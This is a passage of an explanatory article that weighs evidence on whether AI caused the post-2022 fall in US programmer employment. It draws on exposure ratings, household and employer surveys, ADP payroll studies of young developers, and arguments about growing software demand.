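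This does not mean that AI does 75% of programmers' work, because a task can count in full even if most programmers still do it themselves. Claude's users may also be unusually interested in coding. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board note that more than a third of Claude queries relate to computer and mathematical occupations, while only 4.2% of prompts on ChatGPT's consumer plans are about programming.

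The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own AI exposure ratings in August 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combined three measures of what AI could do with two measures of what people use it for, one of which is Anthropic's. It ranked occupations on each measure, took each occupation's median rank for each of the two types, and used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations into "low", "moderate", "high" and "very high" exposure. Programmers' scores on these measures point to "very high". They rank first on Anthropic's measure, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) places them in the most exposed fifth on one of the measures of what AI could do.

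High exposure does not show that AI is replacing programmers. If AI halves the time needed to write a program, an employer can keep half its programmers, or keep them all and produce twice as much code. The exposure score is the same either way. BLS warns that its categories do not separate automation from assistance and are not forecasts of job losses. It rates the exposure of both web developers and customer service representatives as "very high", according to TechInformed, but projects that web developer jobs will grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and customer service jobs will shrink by 5%.

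Exposure scores have not predicted job losses well so far. Levanon compared two widely used scores with employment growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations between 2023 and 2025. If exposure led to job losses, the correlation should have been clearly negative, but it was +0.28 for one score and +0.05 for the other.

### The timing problem

Programmer employment fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the yearly changes do not match AI's progress. The household survey's count of full-time programmers fell by similar amounts in 2023 and 2024, then rose in 2025. Meanwhile, AI tools kept improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI scores on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have been small in 2023 and largest in 2025.

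The employer survey pools three years of answers, so most of the decline in its programmer count reflects the same early period. The count did keep falling in 2025, and that timing seems to fit AI better as an explanation.

Firms may have acted before the technology was ready. Crane and Soto note that hiring and firing are costly, so a firm that expects AI to replace some of its staff may stop recruiting in advance. This could explain a fall in 2023, but it makes a rise in 2025 harder to explain, since by then firms had more reason to expect AI to replace staff.

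The 2025 rise in programmer employment may be due to chance, and employment could actually have been flat or still falling. The losses in 2023 are a bigger problem for the AI explanation than the 2025 rise.

### Slower growth in coding jobs

Crane and Soto tested whether the employment trend in coding jobs changed after ChatGPT's release. They used the household survey, which had too few programmers to analyze alone, so they grouped ten occupations in which programming is an important skill. These "coders" made up about 3.7% of US workers in 2022, while programmers made up only 0.29%, or about one coder in thirteen. Developers were the largest occupation in the group, which also includes web developers, database administrators and some physicists.

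Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown could have come from weakness in the industries that employ coders. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant. This number also falls when a whole industry shrinks, so job losses from an industry-wide slump are not counted as specific to coders.

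After this adjustment, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, partly because many people who missed out on coding jobs would have found work in other occupations. Their estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI created by making the economy more productive.

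The broad group includes developers, so relabelling programmers as developers cannot explain the slowdown. Offshoring still could. A slump could too, if managers cutting costs dismiss coders before other staff, because the adjustment assumes that a struggling industry cuts all occupations in proportion.

The results also depend on which occupations count as coding jobs. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, the estimates mostly stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. In most of their tests, though, jobs with little exposure to AI showed no similar slowdown.

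The timing is ambiguous too. The gap between actual and expected coder employment widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which could fit an AI effect if firms waited for better tools. But a formal test for breaks in the trend found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the end of the pandemic from a later change.

The study's results mainly reflect slower growth in other coding jobs, especially developer jobs. The household survey recorded a loss of 97,000 programmers between 2022 and 2024. That would reduce a group of about 5.7 million coders by less than 2%, too little to drive the results.

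Its estimate can still give a sense of scale. A loss of 3% a year adds up to about 9% over three years, while the employer survey's count of programmers fell by 31% between May 2022 and May 2025. An effect of that size would explain a little over a quarter of the fall. AI's true share could be larger, because programmers' work is more exposed than most coding work, or smaller, because AI may not have caused the whole slowdown and much of the programmer decline came before mid-2024.

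### Programmers and developers in the same industries

Levanon used the employer survey to compare each occupation's growth with that of the industries that employ it. Between 2023 and 2025, employment of programmers, web developers and software testers fell relative to total employment in their industries. Adjusted for industry growth in the same way, employment grew by about 2% a year for developers, about 5% for information security analysts and about 17% for data scientists.

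He argues that there is no reason a general hiring slowdown would especially affect the jobs that are easiest to reduce to a set of instructions. He also thinks some of AI's effect is hidden, because building and installing AI systems creates work for developers while the systems reduce the need for other staff.

But offshoring would produce much the same pattern, as Levanon acknowledges, and he does not attribute the decline in programmers to AI specifically. He notes that part of the decline comes from the long-running reclassification of programmers as developers, and that his industry adjustment only partly removes the effect of the 2022 and 2023 technology layoffs.

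His comparison also lacks an earlier baseline for computing jobs, because the 2018 revision of the occupation codes split up those occupations. For most office occupations, he could check whether growth was worse in 2023–25 than in 2015–19. His results therefore show that programmer employment was declining within industries, but not that the decline sped up after ChatGPT. The employer survey's overall count of programmers had been falling at least as fast between 2019 and 2022.

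### Young developers

The most widely cited evidence of an AI effect concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The latest version of their study, from August 2026, follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

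The 19% figure covers all kinds of exposed work, including customer service and accounting. For software developers alone, ADP data on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* show that by 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 was more than 20% below its November 2022 level. Employment fell less in the next-youngest groups and grew among older developers, rising more than 20% for those aged 41 to 49.

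Two of the study's findings support an AI explanation. First, the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while young workers fared no worse in occupations where people mainly use it as an aid. Second, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them.

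The main criticism is that exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with adjustments for several of these differences.

| Adjustment | Gap since November 2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
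| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have hurt the education of recent graduates, or employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But adjusting for education could also remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

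ADP's clients may also not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources agree much better for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points respectively. This makes the ADP results more credible for software jobs than for the economy as a whole.

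The early part of the decline probably had causes besides AI. The Stanford paper *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) finds that, after allowing for changes in each firm's overall employment, the fall among exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024, close to when Crane and Soto's gap widened in the middle of that year. It attributes the earlier losses at least partly to other factors. If this timing is right, AI explains little of the fall in programmer employment during 2023.

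Even a large effect on young workers would explain little of the fall in programmer employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022. If their share of programmers was similar, a 20% fall among them would reduce the total by only about 1.5%. AI could have caused most of the decline only if it also eliminated many older programmers' jobs or led employers not to replace those who left. The Stanford study finds no sign of this among experienced workers in AI-exposed occupations generally, though programmers could be an exception.

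### Unemployment and the demand for software

Anthropic used the household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% who had no measured exposure. The difference between the two rates had not changed significantly since ChatGPT's release. Anthropic did find that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

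The unemployment result is evidence against mass layoffs across exposed occupations, but it provides almost no evidence about programmers, who make up only about 1% of the most exposed quarter of workers. If a quarter of all programmers had lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate for that most exposed quarter would have risen by about 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a change of about one point.

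James Bessen of Boston University argues that AI can make developers more productive without reducing their number. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he reports that the United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released. The employer survey shows a much smaller rise. Software output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% over the previous two decades.

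The number of developers could still grow because demand for software grew faster than output per developer. When software becomes cheaper and better, customers buy more of it, and firms develop products that were previously too expensive to make. Bessen estimates software output growth at about 9.3% a year. If each developer produces 6% more each year, meeting that demand takes about 3% more developers.

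This may not last. Bessen gives the example of textiles, where machines cut the labour needed to make cloth throughout the nineteenth century. Employment grew anyway because cheaper cloth attracted so many new buyers. By the middle of the twentieth century people had enough cloth, and further price cuts no longer created enough demand to protect jobs. Software jobs could eventually decline too if demand for new products disappears, or if AI can make software without human help.

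Rising demand for software does not guarantee more work for programmers. If developers can get code from AI instead of from programmers, a firm that wants more software may hire more developers and no programmers.
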